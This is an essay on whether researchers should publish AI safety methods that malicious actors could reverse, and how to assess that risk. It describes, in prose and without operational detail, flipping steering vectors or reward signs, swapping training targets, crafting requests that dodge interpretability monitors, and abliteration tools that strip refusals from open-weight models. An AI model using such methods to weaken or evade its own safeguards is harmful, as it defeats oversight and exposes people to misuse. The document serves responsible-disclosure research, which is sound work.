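# Publishing AI safety methods that a malicious actor could reverse

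## Safety research and the question of publishing it

AI safety researchers normally publish the techniques they develop to make AI models less harmful, but some of these techniques can also make a model more harmful. For example, a research group might make a chatbot safer by building a scoring system that gives harmless answers a high reward and harmful answers a low one, then training the chatbot to earn as much reward as it can. Someone who reads the group's paper could apply the same procedure to another model and reward the harmful answers instead.

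The group's technique is a safety method, which is a technique meant to make an AI model's behaviour less harmful or easier to check. The reader's use of it is a reversal, which means using a safety method, or what it reveals, to make a model less safe. Some reversals use only what a method reveals and involve no change of reward. For example, a tool that finds weak spots in a model's safeguards so that the developer can repair them also produces a list of weak spots, which a malicious actor (a person or group that intends to cause harm with a model) could use as it is.

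### How developers make a model safer

The language model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine what text it produces for a given input. The developer first adjusts these numbers by training the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes the model fluent and well informed, but the text includes harmful material, and nothing in this training discourages the model from reproducing it.

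Developers therefore train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for the first model. Training adjusts the first model's weights to maximize the average reward, r. Replacing r with −r makes the same algorithm minimize that average. Refusal training is a simpler method in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with the answers it should give. *EASE* (2025), which presents a safety method for small language models, uses refusal training as a baseline.

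Other safety methods act while the model is running and don't change its weights. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave models a short instruction to answer in keeping with the values of a mother and a school principal. Language models acting as critics in the same two roles then reviewed each draft and sent it back with comments if they found it unsafe. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers, the share of unsafe output from DeepSeek-V3 fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. Zhou, Ding and colleagues warn in an appendix that, as with most safety alignment methods, someone could use theirs in reverse. They could do so by inventing malicious roles, which would mean replacing only a few words.

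Whether a malicious actor can reverse a safety method depends a good deal on whether the model is open-weight or hosted. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so a malicious actor can retrain it and discard any safety check meant to run alongside it. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's service. The provider keeps the weights, decides what users may change, and can watch for abuse and close accounts. Still, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by Huawei researchers that included eight commercial models, found safety risks in services that give users more control over the text the model continues from.

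### What a paper releases

A machine-learning paper can release up to four things: the idea, as described in the text; the code that carries it out; the data used to train or test the model; and the weights, which are the finished model. In safety work, the data often include large numbers of harmful requests. *EASE*, for example, used 10,000 adversarial harmful samples to find out where its models needed help.

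These items help different readers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a strong scientific insight matters most to skilled people who had not quite reached it themselves, code matters most to people who could not easily write it, and weights matter most to people who cannot pay for the training. Their account concerns AI research in general, and safety methods may change which items are most worrying. The weights of the finished, safer model can be the least worrying item. The scoring system is more worrying because it contains a working judgement of which answers are harmful, and a reversal needs that judgement.

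### Dual use, information hazards and friction

A technology or piece of research is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI is dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is, and that researchers may not be able to avoid producing work that someone could direct towards harm. They added that foundational research on understanding AI, and on how much control we have over it, appears to be inherently dual-use. That description covers much of safety research. A method that gives a developer finer control over a model's behaviour gives the same control to anyone else who applies it. Reversal is narrower than dual use, because the harmful use must oppose the method's purpose.

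The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a term for the risk that publication itself creates. An information hazard, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it, is a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separated several forms, of which three bear directly on safety papers:

- A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In a safety paper it might be a file of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.
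- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. That a certain method works backwards may be all that a capable reader needs to know.
- An attention hazard lies in pointing to something already public. A malicious actor has countless possible avenues to search, and a warning can shorten the search.

Discussing how a method could be misused may create an attention hazard by pointing malicious readers to the idea. Staying silent is also risky. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. His paper lists ways information can do harm but deliberately leaves open how common or serious those harms are, so calling a result an information hazard is not in itself a reason to withhold it.

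Friction is a design feature or access condition that makes misuse harder without making it impossible. For example, Zhou and colleagues reasoned that because a role description is plain text, another model can read it and reject it if it is malicious. They wrote 50 malicious role descriptions, half openly harmful and half euphemistic, and asked four language models to classify them. The models got 98% to 100% right, and the researchers concluded that the risk of misuse is easy to mitigate.

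That conclusion is too strong. The test set contained no harmless roles, so a checker that rejected every description would have scored 100%. The checker also works only if someone runs it. The provider of a hosted model can screen role descriptions before they reach the model, but a malicious actor running an open-weight model on a private machine can leave the checker out. The checker makes misuse harder, which is useful in some settings, but the paper presents it as closer to a complete solution.

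### Two problems that resemble reversal

Accidental failures of safety methods call for different treatment from deliberate reversal. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* compared 32 models and found that later training, and distillation (training a model to imitate the outputs of another), may systematically weaken a model's safety. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a developer who learns of it can change the training, so there is usually good reason to publish the finding promptly. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar distinction in an appendix. When the danger comes from a deficiency in the technology, they say the main remedy is to fix the technology, before publication if necessary, whereas malicious use also calls for defences outside it. A reversible method may have no deficiency to fix, because it works as designed, and making it more effective may also make its reversal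 more effective.

A single paper can fall into more than one category. For example, if a paper reports that safeguards fail under certain conditions, developers can use that finding to repair the safeguards, but malicious actors can also use it to bypass them.

A safety method may also make models more capable in general. For example, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving a model a role improved its performance on other tasks. People who worry about the pace of AI progress may see this as a drawback. It arises even when every reader uses the method as intended, so screening out malicious roles would not prevent it. A researcher therefore has to consider capability gains separately from the risk of malicious reversal, since a method can have either one without the other.

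### The dilemma

Publishing a reversible safety method and withholding it both have drawbacks. If a researcher withholds the method, developers can't use it to make models safer, and other researchers can't check whether it works. Open publication makes the method available to them, but also to people who would use it to make models less safe, because the researcher can't control who reads it.

The dilemma is sharper for some methods than for others. One consideration is marginal risk, the expected harm that publication adds to what malicious actors could do without it. This risk is probably small for role assignment. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* lists role-play among the predominant ways of drawing bad behaviour out of current models, so a malicious actor learns little from reading that roles can be malicious. Developers learn of a technique that needs few resources and cut unsafe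 answers more than twentyfold for one model on one benchmark. Publishing seems right in this case, but it would be much harder to defend for a method whose reversal was new, effective and easy to apply.

Researchers also use the term "offence-defence balance" to describe whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe took the term from international relations, where scholars had used it for weapons, and applied it to published research. They note that knowledge useful to one side can also help the other. For example, the design of a system that detects an attack can help an attacker build an attack that avoids detection. The balance differs between fields and can differ between two ways of releasing the same result.

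### How the question reached machine learning

Computer security faced a version of this problem long before machine learning did. A researcher who finds a software flaw commonly tells the maker first, waits while the maker prepares a fix, and then publishes. This practice is known as coordinated or responsible disclosure. In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues, 26 authors from universities, companies and civil-society groups, asked how much of it AI research should adopt. In 2019, OpenAI described the staged release of its language model GPT-2 in terms of responsible disclosure. Several large machine-learning conferences now ask authors to discuss the possible harms of their work.

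The 2018 report put forward its ideas on openness mostly as questions. It asked whether researchers might sometimes withhold or delay a finding for security reasons. It suggested studying risk assessments before publication, in which researchers would consider what could happen if a capability became widely available and use that to decide how much to release. It also asked whether anyone could predict with high confidence which capabilities were likely to be abused, and raised the possibility of sharing hazardous results only with organisations that met certain conditions, such as good information security.

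Another proposal, which they called central access licensing, would let people use a capability through a provider without receiving the code. Hosted models work this way. The provider can limit the rate of use and forbid malicious uses in its terms, but they saw drawbacks: well-intentioned researchers also lose access to the underlying technology, an attacker may be able to reconstruct a model by querying it systematically, and power becomes concentrated among a few providers.

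Openness lets researchers build on one another's work, and Brundage and colleagues wanted any restriction to take account of that. They did not argue for general secrecy. The less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which hinders malicious actors but also slows legitimate research. They doubted that limits on the spread of code could succeed alone, since compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced actors could resort to espionage. They also warned against citing the risk of misuse to justify restrictions whose real motive is commercial, and asked those who adopt new restrictions to explain their reasons publicly.

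Reversible safety methods do not fit easily into this scheme. The authors distinguished their subject, deliberate harm, from AI safety research, which they described as dealing with unintended harm, but someone who reverses a safety method uses a tool from safety research to cause deliberate harm. The analogy with software is also weaker when it comes to repair. The authors asked what would count as a patch for an AI system. Nobody has a good answer for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, because the developer can release a better version but cannot recall or change the copies.

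## Testing whether a method can be reversed, and by whom

The dilemma over publication arises only if someone could turn the method against its purpose. A researcher can usually find this out before writing the paper by asking three questions:

1. What would have to change for the method to do harm?
2. What access does that change need?
3. What skill and money does it need?

To answer question 1, the researcher can list everything a user of the method must supply, such as training examples, a reward or a written instruction, and ask what would happen if a malicious actor supplied something else. The change may be tiny, as in role assignment, where it is a few words.

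People have different levels of access to a model. Anyone who uses a chatbot can change the prompt, which is the text the model responds to. Some providers also offer a training interface, where customers submit examples and can use a model trained on them without receiving its weights. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model freely and alter its internal activity while it runs. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper on whether alignment techniques make AI easier to misuse, sorts techniques similarly. Tricking a model with a clever prompt requires only ordinary use, reinforcement learning from human feedback requires at least a training interface, and changing the model's internal activity requires the weights or something close to them.

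Who could reverse a method depends on the access the reversal requires. If it requires the weights of a hosted model, it could be done by the developer's staff, anyone who steals the weights, or a government that can give the developer orders. If the model is open-weight, anyone with a suitable computer could do it. Some reversals require no access to the researcher's model, because a malicious actor can apply the published method to a different one.

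Skill and money are harder to judge. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that alignment research is producing tools for censors, rated the three main stages at which developers control a model:

| Stage | Access needed | Computing resources | Expertise | Ease of change | Depth of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data before training | Training pipeline | Very high | High | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
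| Later training on preferences or rules | Weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| Control while the model runs | Running system | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and Ball and Hackemann were thinking mainly of governments and large AI companies. They are a reasonable starting point, but reversing a method can take far fewer resources than the method itself. According to *Misalignment or misuse?*, very small amounts of further training can overwrite the behaviour that safety training produced. It may take a well-equipped team to give a model new values but not to damage its existing ones. The researcher should therefore estimate the resources needed to make the harmful change itself.

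### Swapping the target

Many safety methods move a model towards a target that a malicious actor can replace while keeping the procedure.

An early OpenAI experiment used the same procedure to train models toward different goals by changing the instructions given to human raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Raters picked the best of four continuations of a passage from a book, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices. For one task, raters were asked to pick the most positive and happy continuation, and for another, the most vividly descriptive. After training with 5,000 comparisons per task, judges preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for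 description. Anyone who could run this procedure and pay for a few thousand comparisons could have used it to train a model toward a harmful goal.

Later methods made the target easier to edit. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a model that follows written principles. A developer can rewrite a principle faster than it can collect thousands of new preferences. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their paper that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems", a passage quoted in *Misalignment or misuse?*.

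Target swaps already occur, though the best-documented examples involve censorship. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is ordinary refusal training with a different list of forbidden subjects. A researcher who asked only whether a refusal method could make a model give dangerous answers would miss this use, so question 1 must cover harm of any kind.

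The change can also be a single instruction. Providers commonly put hidden text, called the system prompt, before the user's message. Ball and Hackemann describe how changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently shifted its answers towards Musk's political views. One added instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", also led to antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. xAI did not need to retrain the model to make these changes, and the result was probably worse than it intended.

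The evidence is more direct for methods whose target is a reward. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had made 15 language models less safe by changing the reward in a training method normally used to improve safety.

Model editing has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Editing methods find where a model stores a particular fact and change a small part of its weights so that it gives a different answer. A developer might use one to correct an error or delete a dangerous association. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that the same methods can insert misinformation as readily as they remove it. Early editing methods also damaged the model's other abilities, which gave users some chance of noticing that something was wrong. Newer methods have largely reduced this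 damage, which helps developers make corrections but equally helps someone who wants to plant a falsehood in an open-weight model and pass off the altered copy as the original.

### Flipping a sign

In other methods the malicious actor can keep the target and reverse the direction. Steering is the simplest example. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record these for examples of a behaviour they want, such as honesty, and for examples of its opposite, and take the average difference between the two. This difference is the steering vector, v. If h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, the developer replaces them during use with

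h + αv

where α is a positive number that sets the strength of the effect. This pushes the model towards honesty. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives

h − αv

which pushes it away from honesty.

Barez and colleagues say steering vectors can induce harmful behaviour as easily as they suppress it. They also report that vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to make them. That unreliability probably limits malicious actors too, although they can try again when a vector fails, while a developer usually needs a safeguard to work nearly every time. Reversing a vector requires access to the model's activations, so ordinary users of a hosted model can't do it unless the provider exposes those activations. Anyone who can apply the vector to an open-weight model can also subtract it.

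The best-known sign flip comes from drug discovery. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had built a program that proposes new molecules and scores them. In simplified form, the score was

score = predicted benefit − predicted toxicity

so the program searched for molecules likely to act on a disease and unlikely to poison the patient. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology could be misused. Its staff had never considered the matter. As a thought exercise they changed the score to

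score = predicted benefit + predicted toxicity

and ran the program on one of their own servers. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, among them known chemical warfare agents and new molecules with higher predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides by the company's chief executive, who was one of the four, adds some history of the publication.

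Judged by the three questions, this method was easy to reverse. Reversing it meant changing one sign and took little computing power. It didn't require access to the company's software, since similar open-source tools were available to download, and the training data came from a public database. The level of skill required is less clear, because the people who did it had decades of experience in the field, and a novice might not have known which data to use or how to recognise a plausible result.

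The exercise also did not establish that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, states the finding more narrowly, saying that someone can redirect such a system with little more than a change of sign and that the search then yields many candidates. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical weapons. He may well be right that the program would add little to what malicious actors can do, but that doesn't make the method any harder to reverse.

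When the company ran the reversal, it created a hazardous file that had not existed before. Urbina and his colleagues withheld details of their approach from the published article, and according to Ekins the editor and reviewers then removed more. Ekins now recommends assessing benefits and risks before starting, and asking whether the work should be done at all. In this case, the company could have predicted the result from the formula, since a score that subtracts predicted toxicity will favour toxic molecules once the sign changes. Where the formula leaves doubt, a researcher can often test the reversal on a harmless substitute, such as cheerful and gloomy text, and learn most of what they would have learned from the dangerous version.

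OpenAI ran a version of that experiment by accident, although the outcome was less harmless than gloomy text. During the work on GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues trained the model to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the opening passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's prediction of how much people would like the continuation. The second term is a penalty that compares the probabilities that the model in training, π, and the original model, ρ, give to the continuation. The penalty grows as the new model drifts away from ordinary language, and β sets how much it counts.

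While tidying the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Usually this would have produced incoherent text. The same bug, however, also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the combined result was a model that pursued negative sentiment while still writing natural language. In effect it was maximising

−r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The researchers had told the human judges to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if it was cheerful. The reward model had learned this rule, so with the sign reversed, explicit text earned the highest reward. The language model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only once training had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

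The researchers had added a rule to keep offensive text out, and that rule determined which kind of offensive text the model produced. The accident required no skill, but it happened inside OpenAI, which already had the weights, the trained reward model and the computers. An outsider would have had to obtain or rebuild all of these.

A researcher who tests a method by reversing its whole objective may get nonsense and wrongly conclude that the method is safe to publish. In both cases, part of the original objective stayed the same. The drug program still looked for molecules with an effect on the body, and GPT-2's training still favored fluent English. The test should reverse only the part of the objective that concerns safety.

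### Using knowledge of a defence to avoid it

The usual concern about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is that someone could reverse a method using only what a paper reveals. Suppose researchers find the internal mechanism a model uses to recognise and refuse dangerous requests, or build a monitor that raises an alarm when certain internal features become active. Barez and colleagues point out that a reader who knows what the mechanism responds to can look for requests that don't trigger it.

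An attacker does not have to change the method here, so question 1 becomes what the paper reveals that would help someone get past the defence. The attacker may need only an ordinary account with a provider that uses the defence. The skill required varies widely. A general statement that a provider monitors internal activity helps an attacker little, but an exact account of which features it watches, and at what threshold it acts, could save weeks of trial and error. How much the paper helps also depends on whether the deployed system is similar enough to the one in the paper for knowledge of one to transfer to the other.

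The most informative test of a defence assumes that the attacker has read the paper. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers test a system before deployment against adversaries who fully know its safeguards. If the defence holds up, publishing its design gives attackers little help. A failure shows that the defence depended on secrecy, which developers would want to know whether or not the paper is published.

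Barez and colleagues call interpretability methods inherently dual-use, but they do not think this justifies restricting interpretability research, because openness helps people find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They do think researchers should sometimes withhold a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour. These positions are compatible because one concerns a whole field and the other a particular result. Knowing that a paper is about interpretability therefore helps very little in deciding what to publish, and authors have to apply the test to what their own paper discloses.

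Research on robustness aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile. According to *Misalignment or misuse?*, such research may have no equally direct path to misuse, because it stabilises a model's existing behaviour rather than introducing new behaviour. A footnote in the paper adds that if the developer chose the model's goals badly, robustness would also make them harder to correct. A malicious developer might welcome that, but an ordinary user would gain nothing from it.

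### Removing dangerous material from training data

Data filtering is difficult to reverse. Before training a model, the developer searches the enormous collection of training text and removes documents it considers harmful. Simple filters block certain websites or count forbidden words. More advanced ones use a classifier, a model trained to sort documents into categories, which can recognise a subject even when the obvious words are missing.

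Filtering the training data produces a model that never saw the material. Ball and Hackemann observe that such a model cannot produce the missing information unless someone adds it through later training or supplies it in the prompt. A malicious actor would therefore need to have the information already, and knowing how the filter worked doesn't provide it. Retraining from scratch without the filter would restore the information, but only a very well-funded organisation with its own training pipeline could afford that, and it could have left its data unfiltered in the first place.

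A training data filter can be reversed by changing what it removes. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies remove politically problematic material before training and keep lists of keywords for the purpose. The expense of filtering is an obstacle for individual criminals, but not for a government or a large company. Ball and Hackemann also mention evidence that some Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, which they attribute to the influence of state censorship on the available text. If they are right, a government can affect models it has no access to. But that effect comes from controlling the internet, and would exist even if nobody had published a paper on filtering training data.

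The answers to the three questions are almost opposite for filtering as a method and for the filter as a tool. A classifier that finds dangerous documents so that a developer can delete them will also find them for someone who wants to read them. Running a finished classifier over a collection of text costs far less than training a large model. A list of the removed documents would be even more useful to such a reader, since the searching is already done.

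### Missing the by-products

Authors are likely to miss this because they test only the method named in their paper's title. They ask whether someone could reverse it, conclude correctly that this would be difficult, and write that the risk of misuse is low. But the paper may come with a classifier, a collection of harmful prompts, a reward model or a set of steering vectors, each of which a malicious actor could use on its own.

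With their 2019 OpenAI paper, Ziegler and colleagues released their code, trained versions of a smaller model with 124 million parameters, and some of the human judgements they had collected. This was harmless for a project about cheerful prose and news summaries. But if a project used the same procedure to teach a model about weapons or fraud and released the same kinds of files, the human judgements would amount to a guide to which answers are most dangerous. The adversarial samples behind *EASE* raise a similar concern, whether or not anyone can reverse *EASE* itself.

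Classifiers deserve particular attention because, as Ball and Hackemann note, building one takes machine-learning expertise and training infrastructure, while using a released one takes only moderate resources. They add that making a classifier more accurate also makes it more useful for censorship. Suppose a group publishes a classifier that blocks a chatbot's harmful answers. The classifier can score any text for harmfulness, so a malicious actor could use those scores to reward a model for harmful answers instead of penalizing it. The group could miss this risk because switching the classifier off only returns the chatbot to its earlier state, which makes the method look almost impossible to abuse. It would find the risk only by asking the three questions about the classifier separately.

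By-products can also lower the skill needed to reverse a method. Barez and colleagues published their survey with code notebooks that reproduce key findings, for readers to run and learn from. They also describe research in which language models select and apply interpretability tools on their own, and give the example of an agent that could build and test a steering vector without human help. These tools are valuable to students and safety teams. But an author who rates a reversal as difficult because it takes specialist knowledge should check whether the paper's code, or an AI agent running it, already supplies that knowledge.

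The practical remedy is for authors to list, before submission, everything the project produced, including files they don't plan to release, and to ask the three questions about each item. Unreleased files belong on the list because other researchers may ask for them later, and a skilled reader may be able to recreate them from a description in the paper.

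## Estimating how much publication would help a malicious actor

A researcher who finds a way to reverse a method has shown only that harm is possible. The case against publishing it also depends on four claims about the people who might read the paper:

1. Someone wants to do the kind of harm that the reversal makes possible.
2. That person doesn't know about the reversal and wouldn't soon learn of it in another way.
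3. They can understand it and put it to use.
4. It serves them better than the alternatives they already have.

All four conditions have to be true of the same actor for publication to make much difference. A fraudster may want to do harm but be unable to follow a technical paper, and an intelligence agency may be able to follow it but have known the method for years.

A simple formula combines these claims into an estimate of marginal risk. For each group of potential malicious actors,

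added harm = n × (p₁h₁ − p₀h₀)

where n is the number of people in the group, p is the chance that one of them causes harm, and h is the amount of harm that person would do. The subscript 1 stands for a world in which the paper is public, and 0 for one in which it is not. Adding up the groups gives the marginal risk. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but writing them down guards against a common mistake, which is to consider how dangerous people would be after publication and forget how dangerous they already were.

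### Who gains most from a paper

Shevlane and Dafoe built a framework for judging whether publishing research leads to more misuse. Half of it concerns defenders. The other half covers what attackers would know without the paper and what they could do with it, and five of its factors matter here:

- Independent discovery is the chance that attackers would work the knowledge out themselves. Many people could think of malicious roles for a chatbot, but few could locate the internal mechanism behind its refusals.
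- Sharing among attackers determines how far a discovery spreads after one of them has made it.
- Receptiveness is whether attackers will notice the research and understand it. This depends partly on how much the authors explain and where they publish.
- Sufficiency is how much of what an attacker needs is in the paper. Some papers contain everything, while others are useful only to someone who can invest heavily in equipment and further knowledge.
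- Transferability is how easily attackers can turn defensive knowledge into a better attack. It is high for any safety method that a change of sign or target can reverse.

Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss the argument that someone else will publish the result anyway, but they think researchers should leave it out of the decision.

The people who gain most are those with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Experts above it would have found the method without help, and people below it can't use the paper. An example with invented numbers shows how much the middle group can matter:

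| Group | People | Chance of causing harm without the paper | Chance with the paper | Added cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 30% | 31% | 0.1 |
| Competent programmers | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 19 |
| Novices | 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The experts are individually the most dangerous by far, but they account for almost none of the added harm. If the authors also release an easy-to-use tool that raises each novice's chance of causing harm to 0.01%, the tool adds 100 cases, more than five times as many as the paper did.

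Which attackers benefit from publication depends on how hard the result is to discover and to apply. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have discovered it, nearly every attacker able to use it gains from reading about it. If applying it takes almost no skill, even people with very little expertise can benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against considering only the most capable attackers, such as governments, when many others have less talent and computing power.

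### Evidence of motive

Much of the evidence about motive comes from altered models, meaning open-weight models whose safeguards someone has removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined three underground forums and found 32 listings about models without safeguards, mainly for erotic role play, writing malicious code and hacking. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) names modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Together, these sources show that some people are willing to use altered models for these harms.

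The evidence on terrorism is thinner. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) says that what is known about the use of altered models is anecdotal. In one anecdote, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used such a model to research an attack. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026), the director of Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help. That figure covers AI tools in general, so it cannot show how many of the attackers needed an altered model.

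Hadley also sets out the sceptics' view that terrorists have usually chosen technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that many of the predicted uses of AI remain hypothetical. He accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because an altered model on a private computer is cheap, simple and hard to detect. His argument is persuasive for a finished model that anyone can download, but weaker for a research paper, since a person who prefers simple tools is unlikely to start by implementing a method from a paper.

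The estimate also depends on whether malicious actors want what the reversed method does. Reversing a method that makes models more honest might interest fraudsters and propagandists, but it would be of little use to someone who wants accurate instructions for a weapon. "Malicious actors might use this" is too vague to assess, so authors should say which kinds of actors they have in mind and what those actors want.

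### What malicious actors already know

Knowledge about removing refusals spreads easily. Lin and colleagues found experienced users on the underground forums guiding newcomers and giving them scripts. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and counts at least 1,055 accounts that published altered models between January 2024 and March 2026. Most published only one such model. Another paper on removing refusals would give such people little they couldn't already find.

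When a reversal is new, sharing increases how much publication could help malicious actors. One reader who understands the paper can write a script that everyone else can use. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies of altered models, small enough to run on ordinary computers, and three accounts had made 52% of them. An author may be right that very few malicious actors could follow the mathematics, but many more might be able to use the result.

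Before submitting a paper, authors can check whether a reversal is already known by searching for it, as well as for the method, in research papers, code repositories and public descriptions of altered models. If they find working instructions for the reversal, the paper would probably give a malicious actor little extra help. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, since malicious actors have no reason to announce what they know.

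### From a paper to a working tool

A research finding can reach people who would never have read the paper, as happened with abliteration, an edit to a model's weights that removes much of its ability to refuse. For this technique, 10a Labs cites a 2024 interpretability paper by Arditi and colleagues that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. For more than a year, using the technique required a working knowledge of models' internals. In late 2025, a programmer released a free tool that does the edit with one command.

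In the 22 months before the tool appeared, people published about 89 newly altered models a month on Hugging Face. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts publishing them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. These counts are approximate because 10a Labs used an AI model to label the entries and no human checked its accuracy. The timing strongly suggests that the tool caused much of the increase, since it accounted for more than half of the newly altered models published in its first month.

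Use of altered models followed a different pattern. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website for sharing code, for applications that run on altered models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the tool existed, and coincided with improvements to a service that makes models easy to install. A shortage of altered models doesn't seem to have been holding application developers back.

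This is only one case, but it suggests that authors should ask how much work it would take to turn their paper into a working tool, and who might do it. That person need not be malicious. The developer of the abliteration tool told NPR that he objects to a small set of companies deciding what is acceptable. A hobbyist with similar views could build such a tool in good faith, and malicious actors could then use it without knowing about the research.

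Whether an altered model is enough to cause harm also depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants a chatbot to write abusive messages needs only the altered model, but someone who wants a biological weapon still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it. *Misalignment or misuse?* cites two 2024 studies in which some groups planned a biological attack using only the internet, while others also had a language model. Neither study found a significant difference in how viable the plans were. The paper adds that later tests by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that models are becoming more useful for such work, so the 2024 results offer limited reassurance about current models.

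### The reply that misuse is already cheap

People often reply that one more paper makes no difference, because anyone who wants a harmful model can get one cheaply. Early experiments support this view. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes one that undid an open-weight model's safety training for under $200. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them.

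The cost has stayed low for newer and much larger models. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports on an April 2026 evaluation by Yong and colleagues of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An expert cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% while preserving nearly all its capabilities. This took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing. Tools have since reduced the need for expertise for some models. The head of an AI security company told NPR that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do what used to be a job for a senior employee at a leading AI laboratory.

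Most people who want an altered model don't need to make one. NPR found over 6,000 abliterated models listed on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories of altered models with 43.1 million recorded downloads by September 2025. For comparison, one popular model with its safeguards intact had 38.4 million. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times, for example whenever they start a new cloud machine.

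Lin and colleagues give a higher count, 11,598 models, but it includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is a basic model that its makers released without moderation. About three-quarters of the entries are compressed copies. The count measures how easily people can obtain a model that doesn't refuse, and it overstates how many models someone has deliberately altered.

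Nobody has a good measure of how much harm altered models cause. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs identified, the AI labeller classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or generating malware. The rest could serve either good or bad purposes. NPR mentions legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

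This evidence makes the reply convincing for papers whose methods, when reversed, only remove refusals from open-weight models and do so no better than existing techniques. The reply is much less convincing for other papers.

Making safeguards easier to remove can matter even when removing them is already cheap. Removal cost little before the abliteration tool appeared, yet the production of altered models nearly quadrupled afterwards. Current techniques could also be improved. Lin and colleagues tested samples of altered models on 55 harmful prompts. Models altered by further training answered without refusing 78% of the time, and those altered by abliteration did so 68% of the time. Hadley notes that abliteration can damage the performance of the largest models. A paper that showed how to avoid the remaining refusals and the damage would give malicious actors something they don't have.

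We can also learn little about other kinds of reversal from evidence about refusals. Models that answer every question don't help someone who wants to secretly plant a falsehood in a model. If a paper describes the first practical way to do something harmful, the ease of doing something else is irrelevant.

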